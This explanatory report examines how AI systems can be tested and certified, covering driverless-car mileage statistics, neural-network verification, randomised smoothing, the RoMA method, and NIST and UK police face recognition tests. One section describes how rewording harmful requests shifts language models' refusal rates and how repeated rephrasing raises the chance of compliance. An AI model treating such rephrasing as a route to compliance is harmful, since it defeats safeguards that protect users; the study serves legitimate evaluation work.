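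A test may also contain no trials from new conditions. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. Six days later, Sataua reports, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The department also cited a car that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles controlling traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so its crash statistics would not have revealed them. Its record on surface streets could not have ruled them out either.

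Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle assumptions that may not hold, by supposing that the system fails whenever they don't. If 2 per cent of a shop's visitors arrive in conditions the test did not cover, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent even after a perfect result on the rest. That is 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, and more testing in the same conditions won't reduce it.

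Trials run before a software update may no longer count after it. Strigini pointed out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes the car and its use stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its mileage. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace it would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout for the calculation to apply.

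A tester also can't assume that each update improves the system. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the American road safety regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The regulator said most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

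### What earlier evidence can add

Taken literally, these requirements would block most launches and nearly all updates. Developers reply that a tester rarely starts from ignorance. They can point to how they built the system, how similar products have performed and how the previous version performed. Bayesian statistics lets a tester count this evidence, but it also lets an optimistic certifier start from a belief that guarantees the desired result.

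Conservative Bayesian inference restricts that freedom. Assessors state only the belief they can defend, and the method fills in everything else with the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and the certificate requires at most one failure in 1,000. The worst case is that the true rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000, with probability θ, or only just above 1 in 1,000. A clean test does least to separate those two possibilities. By Bayes' theorem, the number of clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence is

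n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (0.001 − 0.0001)

| Prior confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 trials | Clean trials needed to certify at most one failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 5,700 |
| 50 per cent | About 3,300 |
| 80 per cent | About 1,700 |
| 90 per cent | About 830 |
| 95 per cent | None |

Good prior evidence can thus cut the test to less than a third of the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires, while weak evidence lengthens it. The comparison is rough, because the rule of three limits how often bad systems pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this system is good. An assessor who starts with a 95 per cent probability that the system is good has assumed the conclusion and needs no test.

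The starting belief therefore needs as much scrutiny as the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs have a scientific basis, but a track record provides one slowly. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded in all n past uses, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90 per cent. For the face recognition example, each success would have to be a similar product that someone had shown to fail at most once in 10,000 trials, which takes about 30,000 failure-free trials per product. A management-system certificate could support such a belief if someone had tested certified firms' products and found that nearly all met the limit. Without those measurements, an assessor has no good way to turn the certificate into a probability.

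When a system is updated, the evidence has to show that the old test results still apply. One inexpensive method is to run both versions on the same inputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the two versions give identical answers on 30,000 randomly chosen images, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that their answers differ on at most about 1 in 10,000 images, and so that the new version's failure rate is higher than the old one's by at most that amount. This works for small updates, but a substantially retrained model will usually give different answers too often.

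Developers can also gather evidence through staged release, starting with a few users and expanding if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and rules that regulators revise as they learn. But Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies slow growth. For an observer with no other evidence, the chance of doubling the total mileage without a failure is 50 per cent. A regulator who wants a 90 per cent chance of completing the next stage without a failure can let the total grow by only a ninth. A developer that expands faster needs further evidence, such as the formal safety review that Waymo (2026) carries out before deployment.

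Monitoring after release helps only if someone notices the failures and knows how much the system was used. American companies have to report driverless crashes but not driverless miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Failures are harder to notice in a shop that uses face recognition. Staff may discover a false alert when they check it, but if the system misses someone on the watchlist, nobody records a failure. A year without a reported miss is therefore compatible with almost any miss rate. To measure the rate, the shop would have to add volunteers to the watchlist, send them through the door and count how often the system flags them.

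## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried. A laboratory may find that a face matcher still recognises a photograph after a few hundred small changes in brightness, but a camera, the weather or an attacker could alter the same photograph in more ways than anyone can test. Researchers can make claims about untested changes in three ways. Formal verification proves that no change in a defined set alters the answer. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, which a small change cannot overturn. Statistical estimation measures how close random changes come to causing a mistake and uses this to calculate how often they would cause one.

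Each method needs a perturbation set. For images, researchers usually let every pixel value move up or down by at most a small amount ε. They call a network N locally robust at a photograph x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀

"Local" means that the statement concerns one photograph. It does not extend to the next person through the door.

### Formal verification

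A verifier is a program that takes a network, a perturbation set and a required property. It returns either a proof that the property holds throughout the set or a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that violates the property. If it runs out of time, it returns neither.

The most successful verifiers calculate bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs x − y if that is positive and zero otherwise. A second neuron does the same with y − x, and the network adds the two outputs. The verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 0.3. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, so the verifier first calculates an upper bound of 0.4 on the sum, which is too loose. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second neuron outputs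 zero and the sum is at most 0.2. If y is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 0.2. These cases cover every input, so the sum never exceeds 0.3.

A network with 300 such neurons could need up to 2^300 cases. The problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every network. In practice, verifiers succeed when their bounds are tight enough to rule out most cases without examining them.

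The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The research version has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five options for turning or carrying on. With so few inputs, engineers can write rules about whole ranges of situations. For example, a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of such a rule covers every situation in the range, so it is much more useful than a statement about one photograph.

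When researchers first checked these rules in 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the rule in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

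The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also handled much larger networks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
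| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Levy and Perl put the limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons, which these results have overtaken. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 cases let only a single pixel change. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, and the winner still left 77 of 200 cases unsettled. (The benchmark's designers had removed the easy ones.)

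For language models, the nearest thing to a proof is much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For 40 per cent of samples, it certifies that the model's predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the words inside the model change by a tiny amount. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 per cent of samples but produced some wrong certificates, so the researchers raised it to 2 and found no more errors in their checks. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it means the result rests partly on testing.

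### Checking the checker, and the price in accuracy

A verifier is software and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner returned one, and Agate, an unfinished entry, returned 955 because of a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, returned none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

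Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples. Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner proved only 123 of them. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it returned ten wrong answers on other networks. A false proof could well go unnoticed on the transformer benchmark, because its designers had already removed the cases with counterexamples that are easy to find. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and a certifier should want such proofs before issuing a certificate.

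Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark in the competition uses classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. If each pixel value can change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the better of two networks classifies 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly and is both correct and provably robust on 66 per cent. With 8 steps, these figures fall to about 57 and 35 per cent. An ordinary network can classify about 94 per cent of such images correctly. A shop would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy for protection against changes in brightness that a customer might not notice.

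### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size because it only requires running them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the answer when a large majority of the copies agree.

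The size of the majority determines how large a change the system can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the majority answer with probability p, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the result, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

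The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the inputs that get the majority answer from those that get another one. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the majority side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the input. Moving the input 0.3 towards the boundary cuts that share to about 75 per cent, and moving it 0.64 cuts the share to 50 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary would reduce the share more for the same move.

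A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image change equally, a distance of 0.64 allows each to change by less than half of one of the 255 steps from black to white. A scarf that changes 10,000 values by 0.3 each changes the image by a distance of 30, nearly 50 times the radius.

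The tester also has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the majority answer, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to about 0.6. If all 1,000 copies agree, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.997 for p and a radius of about 1.4. Testing 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 2, even if they all agree.

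More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but the model also makes more mistakes because it has to recognise faces through the noise. The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so a shop that runs the model once per face to save time does not have it, even if the smoothed version is certified.

### Estimating failures with RoMA

Formal verification and smoothing both cover an attacker who picks the worst allowed change. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, have the easier goal of estimating how often a random change, such as one caused by a scratched lens or a transmission fault, would make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Their method deliberately excludes malicious changes.

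Simply counting failures would take a great many samples if failures are rare, so RoMA uses information from the samples that do not fail:

1. The tester takes an image and makes, say, 1,000 randomly altered copies within the permitted range.
2. The tester runs the model on each copy and records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. A statistical test, the Anderson-Darling test, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, RoMA applies a formula called the Box-Cox transformation to reshape them and repeats the check. If that fails too, RoMA returns no result.
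4. RoMA uses the average and standard deviation to calculate how often the score would exceed a chosen threshold.

In one example, the scores average 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4 per cent of random changes would cause a confident mistake.

RoMA relies on the strong assumption that scores are normally distributed. Fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz examined met this assumption before the scores were transformed. After the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82 per cent of queries in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. The average robustness score leaves out the remaining images, and nobody knows whether the model is less robust on them.

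RoMA's estimate can still be wrong when the sample passes the normality check. In a normal distribution, a score with a one-in-a-billion chance lies six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything much beyond three. The test can therefore show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but the claim depends on the far tail, which the sample is unlikely to reach. Suppose one change in 100,000 triggers a fault that flips the answer completely. A sample of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and RoMA could then report a failure rate thousands of times too low. Levy and Perl concede that missing a narrow, catastrophic weakness of this kind would lead to false certification.

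Smoothing also uses the normal distribution but avoids this problem because the tester adds the noise and so knows its distribution. RoMA relies on the model's own scores being normally distributed.

### How accurate RoMA has proved

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space and calculates exactly what share of it breaks a rule. On six small artificial networks, the two methods' results differed by between 0.06 and 1 percentage point. Levy and Perl cite this error of under 1 per cent as confirmation that statistical verification is accurate enough for safety-critical uses.

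The comparison does not support that. The six networks broke the rule on between about 11 and 95 per cent of inputs, so failures were common and easy to estimate. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 and ten million times a limit of one in a billion. RoMA also produced figures for the study's five ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes, but there were no true values to check them against because Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours.

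A second comparison used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers replaced single characters to imitate typing errors. From a sample of 500 sentences with 500 typos each, they estimated that the model kept the right answer 94.44 per cent of the time. They then tested every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences and got 94.61 per cent.

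This is a close match, but the scores had failed the normality test even after transformation, so RoMA's formal guarantee did not apply. A plain count of mistakes among 250,000 typos would also give a close estimate, so the result supports taking a large sample more than it supports RoMA's shortcut. All these accuracy figures come from the method's developers, and a regulator would want someone else to repeat the tests on networks that rarely fail.

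### From one image to a category

A certificate has to cover more than individual images. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, run RoMA on a sample of images from one category and average the scores. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, the number of independent images needed to keep the chance of overstating the average by more than t below α is

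n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

The inequality holds for any distribution of scores in that range, so the scores don't have to be normally distributed. But halving the margin t requires a sample four times as large.

The researchers tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The average scores ran from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes. They set a margin of error of five percentage points and calculated that the chance of exceeding it was below 0.16 per cent in every category. Even taken at face value, this guarantees only that the failure rate for cats is below about 5.5 per cent, over ten times the estimated 0.48 per cent.

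The calculation also assumed that scores stay within five standard deviations of their average, which again relies on the normal distribution. If scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that a test on 100 images overstates robustness by more than five points could be as high as 61 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would take about 920 images.

The score also depends on which images are tested. For the aeroplane category, the researchers used only pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, so they expected a high score. A certificate that described the result as robustness "for aeroplanes" would mislead a user who needed to recognise biplanes. The developers say the method depends on a domain expert supplying representative samples, which for a face matcher would mean images of the right mix of customers.

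### The two-stage certificate

In the first stage of the certificate Levy and Perl propose, a public authority would set a failure rate and a perturbation set. In the second stage, a tester would use RoMA and gRoMA to check the system against them.

Separating the two stages is the best part of the proposal. It stops a supplier from choosing the limit after seeing the result, and it supplies the pass mark that Article 15 of the EU AI Act lacks. A second laboratory can repeat the test and contradict the first. The laboratory can also rerun the test when the supplier changes the model.

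The authority can also divide the limit among conditions. Each condition contributes its failure rate multiplied by how often it occurs, and the sum has to stay below the overall limit. Suppose a face recognition system may wrongly flag at most 1 person in 10,000. It wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 in ordinary light, 1 in 5,000 in low sun and 1 in 1,000 when people wear scarves. If these conditions make up 90, 8 and 2 per cent of visits, the overall rate is 0.81 in 10,000 and the system passes. If scarves rise to 20 per cent of visits in winter and ordinary light falls to 72 per cent, the rate is about 2.5 in 10,000 and the system fails. The certificate therefore depends on knowing how often each condition occurs as well as on testing the software.

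Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system. They divide its hazards into glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and set a limit of one failure in a billion hours. But they report no images, sample size or measured failure rate, so the example explains the procedure but cannot validate it, contrary to what they write. The limit also applies to hours of driving, while the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If every image the system got wrong counted as a failure, the permitted failure rate per image would be about one in a hundred trillion.

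The sample size is a worse problem. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate it in advance for a limit of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the number. With a margin of one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images. A laboratory that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound requires 4.6 billion independent trials for the same limit and confidence, which would take the same laboratory about 77 minutes once it had the images. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

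A regulator could keep the two stages but use a zero-failure test in the second when a laboratory can run enough samples to test the limit. This would take more samples than RoMA, but it would not rely on assumptions about the shape of a distribution nobody has observed.

### Choosing the perturbation set

All three guarantees depend on the perturbation set, so whoever chooses it largely determines the result. Levy and Perl have a regulator and the developer choose it together. But if the scores fail the normality test, they suggest that the tester narrow or redefine the set until the scores pass, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typos. In the film review experiment, the same BERT model kept its answer for about 97 per cent of word replacements and 95 per cent of typos. Switching from typos to similar words would have cut the reported failure rate from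 about 5 per cent to about 3 per cent without improving the model. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to flag whatever it leaves out, but users would still make typos that the certificate doesn't cover.

The sets of input changes that are convenient for mathematical proofs often have little to do with what happens to a camera. One competition benchmark uses real camera movement, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 cases. But the permitted movement is on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, so the set doesn't include a customer turning their head. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases. This is closer to natural variation, but the proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

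Natural variation and attacks also need different sets of inputs, as Tamponi and colleagues illustrated with medical images. An attacker may need only one bad input in a billion, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. A proof or a smoothing radius rules out every attack within the set, but an attacker can go outside it. Someone trying to fool a face matcher is more likely to wear patterned glasses than to adjust every pixel by one step.

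A provably robust answer can still be wrong. Robustness is measured by comparing the model's answer for an altered photograph with its answer for the original, so a face matcher that mistakes one sister for another may be provably robust. A network that returned the same name for every face would be perfectly robust. gRoMA leaves out images that the model misclassifies, so its scores of over 99 per cent don't cover the roughly 6 per cent of standard test images that the tested network got wrong. The competition's figures for CIFAR-10 count only answers that are both correct and provably robust, which solves this problem for images with known labels. To extend the result to new customers, a laboratory still has to treat those images as a sample and apply the ordinary statistics of testing.

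### Changes of wording

Rewording a request without changing its meaning can affect how a language model responds. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models, most of them fairly small, 160 harmful requests in 20 versions each. The versions differed in capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence but kept the same meaning. Another model judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal.

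For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it differed by 20. Levy and Perl write that "leading" models switch between refusal and compliance at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. This overstates the result, because the upper figure comes from a single model and the experiment included none of today's strongest models.

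Differences of this size can still decide whether a system passes. China's standard for chatbots requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of certain questions. A model that refuses 97 per cent with one wording and 92 per cent with another would pass or fail depending on which wording the test writer chose.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests, where engineers know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour will also withstand a slower one. No comparable theory predicts a language model's answer to one version of a question from its answer to another. For high-risk uses, they would require a human in the loop and audits of what the system does in practice.

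Their experiment is a good argument against testing with one fixed wording, but it doesn't rule out testing. A laboratory can draw wordings at random from those that real users write and estimate the average refusal rate. That average is less useful for assessing the risk from a user who keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies. If the model refuses each version with 95 per cent probability, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 20 versions has a 64 per cent chance of success. A guarantee against this would have to cover every rewording, and nobody has such a proof for a model of this size.

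## Laboratory tests of face recognition

Face recognition developers have submitted their software to the US standards agency NIST for independent testing since 2000, which is rare in AI. Entry is free and open to any organisation worldwide, and NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. In October 2026 the main table listed algorithms from 451 developers, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by Neurotechnology, one of those developers.

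### How the NIST test works

A developer sends NIST a compiled software library. NIST runs it on photographs from US government files, such as visa applications, police mugshots and pictures taken at borders. NIST withholds these photographs so that developers can't train on them. The software isn't allowed to learn from them during the test either, as NIST's Chuck Romine told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* in 2020.

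In one-to-one matching, one of two tasks NIST tests, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a passport. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly accepts, and the miss rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter match threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate, so NIST compares algorithms at the same false match rate, often one in a million, and ranks them by miss rate.

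In one-to-many matching, the software searches a database for the person in a photograph. It can return a list of the closest faces for someone to examine, or report only faces that score above a threshold, as a shop's alert system does. Matching with a threshold is harder. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came top of the list but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A detective could still find that person on the list, but an automatic alert system would either miss them or raise many false alerts.

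NIST's face recognition tests are more rigorous than most tests of language models, because developers can't choose easy photographs or keep a poor result private. Language model developers often run the tests themselves, the questions may have leaked into the training data, and outsiders rarely hear about poor results.

The samples are also large enough to measure rare errors. NIST's visa photographs cover more than 100,000 people, which gives about five billion pairs. Each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, but there are enough of them to measure a false match rate of one in a million. A laboratory with 400 volunteers would have only about 80,000 pairs.

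Repeated entry weakens the test because developers can submit new algorithms every few months and keep whatever changes raised their score. This slowly fits the software to the test images, even though developers never see them. The test includes so many people that overfitting to particular faces is unlikely, but developers may concentrate on visa photographs and mugshots at the expense of the kinds of images their customers have.

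### Current error rates

The table shows one-to-one results from 19 October 2026, compiled by Neurotechnology. The company sells face recognition, but its own algorithm leads in none of these rows. The median is the middle result among the developers NIST lists.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20 per cent | 0.44 per cent |
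| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 per cent | 0.61 per cent |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.14 per cent | 0.78 per cent |
| Visa and border photographs, head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in a million | 0.24 per cent | 3.85 per cent |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28 per cent | 4.70 per cent |
| Border and unattended kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34 per cent | 13.17 per cent |

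The best algorithm misses 1 in 500 genuine pairs on mugshots and 1 in 30 on kiosk photographs, where people often look down or stand partly out of the frame. The median algorithm misses about 1 in 8 of the kiosk pairs. The people at the kiosks were cooperating with the camera, unlike shoppers walking through a door.

Romine reported that the best algorithms of 2018 failed in about 0.25 per cent of one-to-many mugshot searches. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for NEC. Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reports that the leaders have since drawn closer together in accuracy.

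A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a watchlist multiplies it. Suppose a shop has 10,000 people on its watchlist, half of them women. NIST's one-to-one figures come from pairs of the same sex, so each visitor has about 5,000 chances of a false match at that rate. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would get about five false alerts daily. To flag at most 1 innocent visitor in 10,000, the system would need a false match rate of about 1 in 50 million. That would require a stricter threshold, which would raise the miss rate above the figures in the table. These estimates are rough because they treat comparisons as independent, but they show why a buyer can't infer a shop's false alert rate from a one-to-one ranking.

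### Between the ranking and the customer

Some of the algorithms NIST tests are prototypes that nobody can buy. A customer may also be running an older version than the one in NIST's ranking. ID Tech Wire listed the German company Cognitec among the vendors that stood out in July 2024. British police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software to search their national database. By the end of 2025 the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The 2024 ranking probably covered a version that the police did not have.

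The test also leaves out the customer's threshold, camera, watchlist and staff. Romine described a separate study in which combining trained forensic examiners with algorithms gave the most accurate face identification, but few shops employ such examiners.

A good score can also be for a different task from the one the customer needs. Clearview AI sold American police a tool that searched billions of photographs collected from the web. The company's first submission to NIST's programme, in 2021, was a one-to-one algorithm, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. It ranked near the top, but police were using Clearview to find an unknown person among billions of images, where there are vastly more chances of a false match. About a month later NIST published results for a one-to-many algorithm from Clearview, which came in the top ten of about 100 developers. That was much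 better evidence for the product, although NIST's largest test database held about 12 million people and Clearview advertised 10 billion images.

### "NIST certified"

NIST issues no certificates for face recognition software and sets no pass mark, although vendors and trade media often describe products as "NIST certified". In practice the phrase means that a vendor took part in NIST's tests, regardless of how its software ranked. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks*, a guide from a company in the industry, warns buyers that NIST "evaluates and reports, it does not certify".

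Part of the confusion may come from NIST's fingerprint programme, which checks whether software produces data that meets the specifications for US government identity cards. In *Neurotechnology+0117 MINEX III* (2026), a report card from that programme, NIST reserves the right to "decertify" software later found to violate those specifications. Neurotechnology takes part in both the fingerprint and face programmes, so it can correctly speak of NIST certification for a fingerprint product but not for its face matcher.

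Since 2019, NIST has required developers to show high accuracy in one-to-one matching before entering its one-to-many test, and it set a new minimum in October 2026, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). This keeps out weak algorithms, but it doesn't show that the rest are good enough for a police force or a shop.

### Testing the British police's software

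Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search it about 25,000 times a month to identify people in footage from security cameras, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government commissioned independent testing in winter 2023, about ten years after adding face recognition to the database.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the version of Cognitec's software that police were using. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some of their photographs were in the style of custody images, while others were selfies or pictures taken indoors and outdoors without controlled lighting. NPL searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 police custody photographs, chosen to include equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

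In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's own reference photograph. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that found it. NPL removed that photograph for another 3,914 searches, so any match was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned a match.

Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With one, the results in National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) depended heavily on the setting:

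| Match threshold | True positive rate, all | False positive rate, all | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

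Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 found another 7 per cent of the people in the database. It also raised the false positive rate from zero to 9.9 per cent for Black women, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. Results also differed by race at the strictest setting, which found 91 per cent of white people but only 87 per cent of Black people.

Neither NPL nor the Home Office names the threshold that police used. But the Home Office says the true positive rate at that threshold was over 99 per cent, which in NPL's results requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At such thresholds, about a tenth or more of the searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned somebody else. This mainly harms that other person, who may become a suspect if the officers reviewing the match wrongly accept it.

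The 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people, so they weren't independent. At a threshold of 0.8, NPL gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false positive rate. Independent searches would have given about 0.26, so the sample was only as precise as about 1,000 independent searches. The false positive rate of 0.04 per cent for white people probably comes from a single volunteer, so a claim that the software was "over 100 times worse" for Black people would be shaky. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.04 per cent for white people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

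Each group's share of wrong matches also depends on the mix of people police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the wrong top matches when NPL gave every group of volunteers equal weight. When NPL weighted the volunteers to resemble people arrested in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent, and white men became the largest group at 29 per cent.

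### A perfect score for Idemia

NPL ran the same test on an algorithm from the French company Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen for a new national service. According to NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale gave a perfect result. The software found the right person in all 3,513 searches where that person was in the database and returned nobody in the 3,914 where the person was not, so there was no difference between groups.

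This is much better than Cognitec's result, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the searches were again worth about 1,000 independent ones, the rule of three can only rule out false positive rates above about 1 in 350. For the 60 Black women in the test, the limit is several times higher. NPL also found the perfect range from this test's own scores, and new photographs might not leave such a clear gap between scores. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored about as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. NPL left those comparisons out of the false positive analysis.

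Police searches are harder than the test in at least two ways. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. And the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with the whole face visible, while police often start from a frame of security footage. NPL warns that image quality can change the scores, so police may have to adjust the threshold.

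Outside the range of thresholds that gave perfect results, differences between groups reappeared. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 5 per cent overall, 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a high threshold, the software found 95 per cent of people overall but only 90 per cent of Black women. The favourable result therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves police free to change the threshold later "as a matter of operational policy".

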